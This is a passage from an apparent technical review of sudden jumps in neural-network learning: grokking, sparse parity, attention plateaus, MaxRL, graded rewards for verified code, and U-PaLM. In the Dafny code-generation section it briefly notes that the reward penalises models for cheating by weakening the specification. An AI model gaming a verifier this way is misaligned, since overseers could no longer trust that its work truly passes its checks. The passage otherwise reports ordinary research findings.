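Although this probability is a soft score, it can make a change look more sudden than it is. If cross-entropy fell steadily from 5 to 1, by one unit every 1,000 steps, the probability would go from 0.7% to 1.8%, 5%, 14% and 37%. On a graph, it would appear to rise suddenly near the end. But at that rate, the probability would grow by a factor of at most 2.7 between checkpoints. To go from 1% to 50% in one interval, the cross-entropy would have to drop by 3.9, so a large enough jump in probability implies an abrupt fall in the loss.

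The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head determines how much a token draws on each earlier one. Before the jump on the copying task, two important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers ran the checkpoint from just before the jump with some of its heads forced to use the next checkpoint's attention weights, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried each head separately, chose the 16 that most raised the probability of the correct token, and then replaced the patterns of those heads together. This recovered most of the later model's performance, so the earlier model could already do the rest of the computation once its heads attended to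 the right positions.

The experiment makes the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier, and it requires giving the earlier model attention weights that a later one computed for the same prompt. It therefore shows what was missing just before the jump, but not whether the missing patterns had been forming slowly.

Each result also concerns a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues chose this method because a model learned to answer different prompts of the same kind at different times. In the largest model, different copying prompts relied on some, but not all, of the same heads. The sets of 16 heads chosen for these prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as randomly chosen sets would.

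To study the cause more directly, they trained small transformers on artificial data for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. They trained the network on cross-entropy, and its loss on each output bit plateaued before dropping sharply. One drop came as two attention heads learned which inputs to use. When the researchers added a constant to the attention scores for the correct inputs, the loss fell smoothly and almost immediately.

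In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows made the plateau longer, even though the rule was no harder. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the correct attention pattern built in, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps. The experiments used no hard score, so these plateaus came from the difficulty of finding the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues caution that their language models had fewer than a billion parameters and that they tested only elementary abilities.

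### Whether pooled models can show a jump

In contrast to these results, Sun and Wang reported in 2025 finding no sharp transitions on twelve benchmarks in leaderboard data. Leaderboards pool models from many developers, so they offer far more data points than any one model family, but pooling can also hide jumps.

Suppose that every model family jumps from zero to 80% accuracy at some size, and that these sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. On that scale, the average accuracy across families would rise in a straight line, from zero at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 10 billion and 80% at 100 billion, even though every model scores either zero or 80%.

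Thresholds differ between model families, as the comparison of LLaMA with GPT-3 shows. An average over pooled models could jump sharply only if most families crossed their thresholds at about the same size. The lack of a sharp jump in the average is therefore evidence against a universal critical size, but not against jumps within families or during a single training run.

A jump that is lost in the average could still be visible in the scores of individual models. In the invented example, every model would score either zero or 80%, so the gap would be obvious. Such gaps are harder to see in real benchmarks because they combine many questions. Plotting scores against pretraining loss would bring the results of different model families closer together, but only after correcting for differences in text and tokenization.

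Leaderboards also usually report accuracy, so they cannot show how the same models would look under a soft loss.

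## Whether gradual progress is hidden beneath a flat loss

When small networks learn algorithmic tasks, the soft loss they train on often stays flat for much of the run and then drops, as it did in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments. All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain this drop, so researchers have looked inside the networks for progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before performance changes.

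### A few hidden bits among many

The simplest case is sparse parity, a type of puzzle that Michaud and colleagues combined by the hundred. The answer is 1 if k hidden bits in a random string of n bits include an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose n is 6 and the hidden bits are the first, third and sixth. In the string 101100, two of those bits are ones, so the answer is 0. Only the hidden bits affect the answer, so changing the sixth bit would change it to 1.

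A network that uses the first and third bits but not the sixth is right only half the time, because the sixth is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Any other wrong choice of bits gives the same accuracy, so accuracy doesn't show how close the network is to the right choice. The number of ways to choose three bits rises from 20 with six bits to 19,600 with 50.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with two to four hidden bits, using three soft losses, including cross-entropy. Every kind of network could learn the task, and in almost all of them the loss and the error rate stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. During this plateau, the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily. The exceptions were two wide networks with a polynomial activation function, whose error fell from the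 start, so the plateau depends on the architecture as well as the task.

### Why this is not blind search

A network with a flat loss does not seem to be searching at random for the right bits. If it were, some runs should finish early. Out of a million random searches for three bits among 50, about 51 would succeed on the first guess. Barak and colleagues plotted the finishing times of a million training runs and found none near the start. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples also finished at similar times, so lucky examples do not explain when the loss drops.

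The gradient contains a faint signal from the beginning. To see it, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity is the product of the hidden bits. Take one neuron that adds up all the bits with equal weights and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a simple loss equal to minus the output times the answer, gradient descent changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average of:

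(product of the hidden bits) × (bit i) × (1 if the sum is positive, 0 if not)

If bit i is one of the hidden bits, it appears twice in the product and cancels out, leaving k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product has k + 1 bits, and its correlation with the sign of the sum is usually weaker. With five bits, two of them hidden, the average is 3/16 for each hidden bit and −1/16 for each of the others. One small step therefore raises the weights on the two hidden bits and lowers the other three, even though a single neuron cannot compute the parity.

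Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For this neuron, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n^((k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). Their proof that a full network learns the task requires very large batches, but in their experiments networks learned even with one example per batch.

The signal builds up slowly because the hidden bits are useful only in combination. Barak and colleagues show this with a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, each containing one hidden bit. The gradient on one hidden bit's weight is then the product of the weights on the others. If these weights all equal v and the step size is 1:

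dv/dt = v^(k−1)

With three hidden bits this becomes dv/dt = v². Training on an outcome reward produces the same hyperbolic growth while the pass rate is small, but no hard reward is involved here. Suppose there are 300 bits and every weight starts at 1. The error rate stays above 49% until the weights on the hidden bits have tripled, which takes about two-thirds of the time needed to reach zero error. With 30,000 bits, the error rate stays above 49% for about 97% of that time.

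### Late generalisation in modular addition

Grokking is late generalisation, in which a network does well on unseen examples only long after its training loss has become low. It differs from the parity plateau, where the training loss remains high.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in a one-layer transformer between fitting its training data and generalising. The network learned addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to generalise to the rest.

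The finished network treats numbers as angles, much like hours on a clock. It converts a and b into sines and cosines, combines them using trigonometric identities, and builds the logit for each possible answer c from terms of the form:

cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is a fixed frequency, and the term is largest when c is the correct sum. A wave that completed a single turn over the 113 numbers would barely separate neighbouring answers, giving the correct answer 1 and the next number 0.998. The network mainly used five faster frequencies, which give the next number an average of −0.39. When Nanda and colleagues removed the directions that carry these waves, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

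They used this account to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the five key frequencies in its logits, so it is low if the trigonometric method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those frequencies, so it is low if the network can rely on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
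|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network gradually moves from memorised answers to the trigonometric method, while its ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step) removes what is left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

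Even the internal changes are not all gradual. The restricted loss curve bends when the test loss begins to drop, and the weights concentrate on a few frequencies quite sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, the training and test losses drop together, though still sharply and after a delay. A shortage of data may therefore explain why the two losses separate, but not why the drop is abrupt.

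In other cases of grokking, the sharp rise in accuracy may be an artifact of how accuracy is measured. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) showed that this can happen when linear networks grok on linear tasks. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a new mechanism. The evidence from modular addition is stronger because the soft loss on unseen pairs also dropped suddenly and the researchers identified the mechanism.

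In a typical grokking experiment, the training loss is close to zero before the network generalises, so it has little room to improve. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, produced late generalisation at a much higher training loss. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training they had chosen beforehand. Over that stretch, the cross-entropy stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%, and the networks got every training pair right. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

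The result needed an unusual training rule that gives each update a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. When the researchers replaced this rule in the hidden layers of deeper networks with a more ordinary normalised gradient, the networks still generalised, but their training loss kept falling as they did so. Networks with one hidden layer also failed to meet the main criterion in all ten runs at each of the moduli 47, 61 and 101.

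### Quiet features in ten algorithms

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for hidden progress on a wider range of problems. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph problems. The 18,544 training runs each used between 10^9 and 10^15 arithmetic operations, or up to 10^16 for multiplication. No run repeated an example, so the networks could not memorise the data first and generalise later.

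For each budget, the researchers took the lowest validation loss of any run. On six of the tasks, this loss improved little over a wide range of budgets and then fell rapidly. For addition, it was roughly constant before dropping almost to zero, while for multiplication it declined gradually before the steeper fall. They saw similar drops when they fixed the network's size, and within single training runs. On one task, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the loss showed a clear drop only for lists of more than 16 numbers.

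Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the networks had learned before the drop. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activations. The researchers looked for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carries in addition. For breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting point, they looked for the queue of points still to be explored. The probes could detect some of these results before the task loss began to fall, and the researchers called them quiet features.

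They then removed features from the activations and measured how much accuracy changed, compared with removing a random direction. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Task | Carry removed | Bit of the first number removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | −41.2 | 0.0 |
| 32-bit addition | −50.4 | −92.7 |
| 64-bit addition | −75.1 | −6.4 |
| 16-bit multiplication | −20.3 | −0.05 |

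Removing the queue in breadth-first search lowered the score by 43.6 points. The carry and the queue clearly matter, but the results for the first number are erratic. The networks may have stored the first number in more than one place, in which case removing one copy would sometimes make no difference.

These tests are also limited evidence about the plateau. The addition networks had 100% accuracy before the researchers removed anything, so the tests show that finished networks use these features, but not that early versions of the features caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features even became harder for probes to read after the drop, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the networks may have switched to other representations.

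Naidu and colleagues think the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so a network with only some of the intermediate results still makes errors. Binary addition shows how this can happen under a soft loss. Each digit of the answer is the parity of three bits, one from each number and the carry. A network that has the carry and only one of the other two bits can do no better than a 50/50 guess. Cross-entropy would fall if the prediction improved, but the prediction can't improve until the network has all three bits.

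### What delays the drop

Showing that a hidden feature causes the drop requires changing that feature during training. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with a one-layer transformer that added neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. For a list beginning 5, 14, 3, the correct output begins 5, 2, 0. The first number is copied, and the next two are the remainders when 5 + 14 and 14 + 3 are divided by 17. The network was trained with cross-entropy loss. It saw new examples at every step, so its training and test losses were practically the same.

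During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, but it mostly repeated the same token for the rest. Its internal representations of different positions became almost identical. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that fell on the numbers needed for each sum. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed, and eventually reached about 0.8.

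Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. When they gave a new network the finished network's embeddings and attention weights and trained only the later layers, the plateau disappeared. A long plateau remained when they supplied the embeddings or the later layers without the attention weights. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck, but they do not explain why it is slow.

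On an easier task, where the network only had to repeat the first number at every position, the loss had no noticeable plateau, but accuracy still had a short one. So the same kind of network can show either a jump that comes from the score or one that is present in the loss, depending on the task.

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) had earlier reported a plateau in the loss in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT, a language-model architecture, to fill in missing entries in a table of numbers. Before the loss dropped, the model copied the placeholder for each missing entry. Afterwards, it predicted the entries accurately, and its attention heads followed patterns that made sense for the task.

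Some evidence suggests that larger language models go through a similar early stage. Gopalani and Hu found that early in the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the representations of successive tokens became nearly parallel and outputs were often repetitive. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average similarity between representations fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These findings do not suggest that particular skills were forming unseen during that stage.

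### Whether hidden progress makes a jump less real

Almost every training run has some quantity that changes smoothly, because each step changes the weights only slightly. Even the number of steps completed rises smoothly before a jump. Nanda and colleagues therefore require a progress measure to precede the jump and be causally linked to it. The attention measure has the most direct support, because changing the attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

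Most of these measures also depend on knowing the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically work out the finished mechanism first and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss uses frequencies taken from the finished network, the attention measure requires knowing the correct attention pattern, and researchers have to know about carries before they can look for them. The training loss alone would have given a researcher no warning.

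Restricted loss is a soft score calculated from the network's own logits, as a defender of the scoring explanation could point out, but researchers calculate it after altering the network to remove everything except the eventual solution. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the GPT-3 models' actual answers were getting closer to the correct ones. On unseen modular sums, the network's actual predictions did not improve in this way during the plateau, even when measured by cross-entropy.

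Some measures need less knowledge of the solution. Barak and colleagues distinguished networks learning a parity from networks training on noise by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to a network's internal features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports other measures that reveal progress on parity and modular addition without analyzing the task, though they are harder to interpret. These results weaken the objection that researchers can find hidden progress only if they already know the solution.

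By freezing later layers, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) controlled when the loss fell separately from when the network learned its features. A flat loss can therefore mean that useful features exist but the rest of the network does not yet use them. This would matter to someone checking a model for new abilities, because a little more training might expose one.

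A jump in behaviour can have a gradual cause and still be abrupt. In Barak and colleagues' simplified network, the weights follow a smooth equation, but the share of training time during which the error is below 49% shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows. A user would find that the network could not do the task for most of its training and then suddenly could.

Hidden progress counts against the quantization model's assumption that a skill is either present or absent. That assumption can describe what the network gets right well, but on these tasks the mechanism behind the skill is only partly built for a long time.

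Researchers often call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with freezing or boiling. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the term is only qualitative unless researchers specify an order parameter (a quantity that distinguishes the phases) and a limit in which the system grows. The parity equation has such a limit. The matter is less settled for grokking, which rival work cited in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) compares to the slow relaxation of glass rather than to a phase transition.

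It is also unclear how far the findings apply to large language models. Gradual progress within one run cannot directly explain GPT-3's jump between model sizes. Naidu and colleagues' results come closer to explaining it, because quiet features also appeared when they compared separate runs with increasing budgets. By analogy, a smaller language model that fails at addition might already compute some of the carries. Testing this would require looking inside the model as well as rescoring its answers. Nanda and colleagues concede that even their detailed measures cannot predict when a jump will come.

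## Whether changing the training objective changes the jump

Training the same network on different objectives can show whether the objective affects a jump, but only if researchers record the score often enough to see how it rises. Many report only the final score, which can show that an objective helps but not whether it makes progress more gradual.

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In theory, training a model on its pass rate p should produce a sharper rise than training it on ln p.

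### How to train on ln p by sampling

A program that can only sample answers and mark them cannot calculate ln p directly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* approximates it with a standard series:

ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The probability that one sample fails is 1 − p, the probability that two in a row fail is (1 − p)², and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, which equals p minus a constant. The terms it drops matter most when success is rare. At a pass rate of one half, ten failures in a row are unlikely, but at one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 samples in a row will all fail.

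The proposed method, MaxRL, restores the later terms by changing one divisor. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and two are correct. For each correct answer, the program computes a change to the weights that would make that answer more probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the two changes and divides by 16, the number of samples, while MaxRL divides by two, the number of successes. If every answer is wrong, MaxRL makes no change.

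The average change over correct answers is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of ln p. It exists only if at least one of the N samples succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected update is:

(gradient of p) × (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

This equals the gradient of the first N terms of the series, so taking more samples brings MaxRL's objective closer to ln p, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning more samples only make the estimate of the same gradient less noisy. The practical version subtracts an average over all the samples to reduce noise, which leaves N − 1 terms instead of N.

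The table shows how much weight each method gives to the gradient of p on a single problem. The GRPO column assumes very large groups of answers.

| Pass rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | MaxRL, 128 samples | ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 16 | 127 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
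| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With groups of 16, GRPO's weight at a pass rate of 0.0001 is about 3.9, a quarter of MaxRL's. Unlike MaxRL, GRPO also gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves.

MaxRL shortens the plateau but doesn't remove it. While the pass rate p is far below 1/N, MaxRL's weight stays close to N, so p follows the same kind of curve as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but N times as fast. In the one-parameter example, raising p from 0.0001 to one half would take about 630 time units with N = 16 samples and 86 with N = 128. It would take 10,017 when training on p and 10.2 when training on ln p.

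### What the logarithm changed in practice

The experiment that most closely matches this theory used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where exact cross-entropy is available for comparison. The researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, with cross-entropy, with MaxRL, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for the correct label. ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 labels, so a random guess is right about once in 1,000.

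With cross-entropy, the classifier improved steadily during training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL closely followed the cross-entropy curve once it had enough samples. These curves support the prediction that training on p lengthens the plateau, but they cannot show that it makes the rise sharper, because the classifier trained on p never left the plateau.

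The next experiment compared final maze scores under MaxRL, GRPO and RLOO, a method that does not rescale rewards according to how rare success is. The researchers gave a transformer with about 3 million parameters a short period of supervised training, so that it could solve some mazes, and then trained it for 9,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a million different mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with four, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The objective clearly affected how much the model learned from its samples, but final scores don't show how abruptly it learned.

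The researchers reported learning curves for SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, trained for up to 50 passes through the math word problems in GSM8K. With GRPO and RLOO, the pass rate peaked after about ten passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook both at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. The logarithm made the average score rise more gradually, plausibly because MaxRL put more weight on hard problems, which take longer to learn, and less on problems the model could already often solve. However, the model's success rate was not near zero at the start of the comparison.

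GRPO and RLOO pushed pass rates on individual problems towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept a wide spread. This fits the idea that training on p separates problems into solved and unsolved ones. But a snapshot with few intermediate pass rates doesn't prove that each problem's pass rate changed suddenly, since it could also have reached the extreme gradually.

For larger models, the main results are again final scores. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, including AIME 2025 and MATH-500. With a perfect grader to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models would need 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models for the same chance of finding one. During training, they also produced at least one correct answer on a larger share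 of problems. That could help more problems leave the plateau, but we can't tell from the average how sharply each one did so.

### Partial credit for proofs about code

Replacing p with ln p gives rare successes more weight, but it doesn't help when every sample fails. A graded reward can still help in that case because it can give failed attempts different scores. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programs that come with mathematical proofs.

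Each program has a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. For a program that searches a list, the specification might say that any position it returns must contain the number the user asked for. A tool called a verifier checks whether the program meets its specification for every possible input. The verifier usually needs proof annotations, such as a statement of what remains true each time a loop repeats.

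Ma and colleagues used two tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in a language designed for verification. In annotation repair, the model gets a correct program and writes the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it gets only the specification and must write both the program and its proof. The model has up to 20 turns and can use the verifier's error messages to revise its attempt.

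The binary reward was 1 for a fully verified program and 0 otherwise. The graded reward used the verifier's list of facts that the proof must establish, which fall into up to five categories. The score is a weighted average of the share proved in each:

partial score = Σ(weight × share proved) / Σ(weight)

Suppose a code-generation problem has two requirements on the final result, which together have a weight of 1, and four safety checks, which together have a weight of 0.5. An attempt that proves one requirement and three checks has a partial score of (0.5 + 0.375)/1.5, or about 0.58. A fully verified program gets a bonus of 2. Cheating, such as weakening the specification, is penalized.

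The table shows the share of test problems that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit raised the score by 22.5 points on code generation but by only 1.5 points on annotation repair. The smaller gain amounts to at most about 12 problems, since the benchmark has only 782. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether either reward produced a sudden rise.

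The average starting score was almost the same on both tasks, so it cannot explain the difference between them, but the distribution of scores across problems might. Ma and colleagues used groups of eight attempts per problem, and they attribute the binary reward's weakness to groups in which every attempt fails, since the model then learns nothing from that problem. If the pass rate on a problem is 66%, all eight attempts fail only about once in 5,600 groups. If it is 5%, they all fail about two-thirds of the time. An average of 66% could therefore include a set of code-generation problems that the model almost never solves. Comparing pass rates on individual problems in the two tasks would test this explanation.

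Code generation also leaves more ways to be partly right, because the model has to get both the program and the proof right. But finer partial credit alone doesn't explain the result. The graded reward for annotation repair was in some ways more detailed, since it also tested whether the model's annotations established facts from a hidden reference proof. It still added little to the binary reward, even though another model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed there was room to improve by solving 95.4% of the repair problems. Partial credit may help only when it leads the model towards a complete solution that it can find.

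The code-generation runs also differed in their helpers, second models trained on annotation repair that could finish the proof. Each helper had trained on the same type of reward as the run it assisted. This probably had little effect on the comparison, because the graded run reached 88.7% even without a helper, 17.7 points above the binary run with one. The graded reward's penalty for cheating may also have contributed to the gap, since the binary reward gives cheating and honest failure the same score.

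### When a model starts near zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, recorded learning curves for a model that at first solved nothing. They wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the machine had to accept any tape containing a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that models could not have seen solutions during pretraining.

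A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters did not solve any of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After 12,800 failures, it is likely that the average pass rate was below 0.023%. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 742 similar puzzles, using 48 puzzles and 16 attempts per puzzle at each step. They compared three reward schemes:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 only if the program passes every test | The pass rate stayed near zero |
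| The share of tests the program passes | The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with less than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| The share of tests first, then 1 only for passing every test | Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 more steps, then the pass rate rose suddenly to nearly 100% |

The graded warm-up made the jump possible but did not make it gradual. Partial credit helped the model reach the point of occasionally solving a whole puzzle, and the binary reward could then reinforce those solutions. Partial credit alone was not enough. For example, a machine that rejects every tape would pass all the tests that call for rejection without recognising any sequence.

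This comparison measures the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show whether a graded reward would make the final rise gentler, because the run that used only the graded reward never acquired the ability. The published settings also list only one random seed, and chance can affect when a run leaves its plateau.

The researchers call this pattern grokking, but it differs from the late generalisation in modular addition because the model here also failed almost all its training puzzles until the sudden rise.

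Sun and colleagues also tested whether a warm-up was useful on another family, where the original model occasionally succeeded. Trained on the binary reward alone, the model improved slowly, with occasional setbacks. After 100 steps of partial credit, the same model improved faster and more steadily. So the objective changed the learning curve even when success was rare rather than absent, but the warm-up made the rise happen earlier, not more gradually.

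Two other changes also shortened the plateau. Saving successful attempts and reusing them in later training made the sudden rise come earlier, although the model then took longer to converge. Adding feedback about failed tests also brought the rise forward, but made training less stable. The first change helped the model learn more from its rare successes, and the second gave it more information about its failures, so both results support the view that the plateau came from a shortage of useful feedback.

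The model's earlier training also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on the target family. Practice with pattern matching led to near-complete success, but practice with puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not. Since an easier set of problems can have a similar effect to a warm-up reward, a jump after warm-up doesn't show the effect of the reward alone.

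Even with a warm-up, the model never solved a complete puzzle from a harder family. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off. A warm-up is not always necessary, however. On 6,000 programming problems about simulating bouncing balls, the model could already solve a few, and the researchers used the binary reward from the start. The share of programs passing every test stayed near zero and then jumped to about 70% at around step 200. Because the problems covered six kinds of simulation, the jump in their average suggests that they shared some important skill.

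Wang, Gao and Ke (2025), in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, used a similar sequence for mathematics. They first rewarded a model for filling in missing parts of worked solutions or putting shuffled steps back in order, then switched to rewarding correct final answers. The reward for ordering was the share of steps in the right place, so a model that swapped two of four steps would receive 0.5.

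This raised the pass rate by a relative 9.86% on average compared with using only the final-answer reward, equivalent to going from 30% to about 33%. The result compares only final scores, so it isn't evidence that the curve was smoother. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because the early stage gave the model information from worked solutions and proofs that the final-answer reward doesn't provide.

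### Squared error and cross-entropy

A reward that gives partial credit is not the only alternative to an all-or-nothing objective. Training can also use a different soft loss, and the choice can matter a great deal when the correct answer is improbable. In the one-parameter example, suppose training minimises the squared error (1 − p)² instead of cross-entropy. With a step size of 1, the pass rate follows:

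dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)³

When p is small, training on this loss is almost the same as training on p, but twice as fast. Raising the pass rate from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes about 5,015 time units, compared with 10.2 for cross-entropy. Only about 0.2% of those 5,015 units come after the pass rate has reached 10%. A soft loss can therefore produce nearly the same long plateau and sharp rise as an outcome reward. Cross-entropy avoids the plateau because its gradient stays large when the correct answer is improbable.

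The result depends on whether squared error is applied to the network's raw output or to a probability computed from it. If the raw output is 0 and the target is 1, squared error on the raw output gives a strong gradient from the start. The plateau appears when a sigmoid converts the output into a probability close to zero, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. A description of an experiment comparing squared error with cross-entropy therefore needs to specify what the network outputs.

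The calculation also leaves out delays that come from the task or the architecture, such as the plateaus Barak and colleagues found on sparse parity with three soft losses.

The calculation also doesn't predict late generalisation. The modular addition experiments by Nanda and colleagues and by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used cross-entropy, so they don't show what squared error would have done. There is reason to expect a difference late in training, because squared error on raw outputs can reach exactly zero, where its gradient vanishes, while cross-entropy always falls a little further as the correct logits grow. A controlled test would vary only the loss, keep the output layer and weight decay the same, tune the step size fairly for each loss, and compare accuracy on unseen examples across several seeds.

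### A different task during pretraining

Researchers can keep cross-entropy and still change the pretraining objective by changing which tokens the model has to predict. In an early example, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) took Google's PaLM models, which had learned to predict each token from the ones before it, and trained them briefly on a mixture of tasks.

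In half of the mixture, the model predicted the rest of a passage from its beginning, and in the other half it filled in missing stretches of text, some a few tokens long and others much longer. The text came from the same data as PaLM's original training. The 540-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.3 billion more tokens, which took 0.16% more computation.

Tay and colleagues tested the new models, called U-PaLM, on 21 BIG-bench tasks. They chose tasks on which PaLM's performance was flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and rose at 540 billion, along with some that were difficult even for the largest model. The largest U-PaLM beat the largest PaLM on 19 of the 21 tasks, with an average score of 67.7% compared with 64.3%.

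On several tasks, including checking a claim against evidence and picking the odd one out of a group of metaphors, U-PaLM's performance began to rise at 62 billion parameters, instead of 540 billion as with PaLM. U-PaLM with 8 billion parameters did better than PaLM with 540 billion on two other tasks: judging whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and naming a shape from its coordinates.

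The extra computation is unlikely to explain such large changes. In a separate comparison, a partly trained 540-billion-parameter model given the new training matched, on average across more than 20 language tasks, one that had used about 2.35 times as much computation under the original objective. A little more training under the original objective would have had a much smaller effect.

Still, the experiment changed more than the objective. PaLM processed each token using only the tokens before it, whereas U-PaLM could also use later tokens within the opening part of a passage. Tay and colleagues suggest that this helped on tasks where the model had to reason about a whole description, so we can't tell from the results how much of the change came from the new prediction tasks and how much from the new attention pattern.

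Their choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the shift. They selected many of them because PaLM did badly at 62 billion parameters, and if some of those low scores were partly due to chance, a slightly different model would tend to do better. The results are final scores for separate models, not learning curves, and with only three model sizes they show that the rise moved but not whether it became more or less abrupt.

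The experiment is best treated as an early demonstration that the model size at which an ability appears depends on how the model is trained, as later work on data mixtures also found. Both PaLM and U-PaLM were trained on cross-entropy, so the experiment does not compare a hard objective with a soft one.

### Giving more weight to weak abilities

An informal proposal called grouped loss aims to make abilities improve more gradually. It starts from the observation that a model can reduce its average loss by improving at common tasks while remaining unable to do rare ones. The proposed remedy is to put training examples into groups according to the ability they require, calculate the average loss ℓ in each group, and minimise the sum of the squares:

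grouped loss = ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + ℓ₃² + …

Squaring each group's loss makes the worst groups count more. If the loss is 2 on arithmetic and 0.5 on poetry, a small improvement in arithmetic lowers the total four times as much as an equal improvement in poetry. Training should then put less weight on further gains in poetry while the arithmetic loss is still high.

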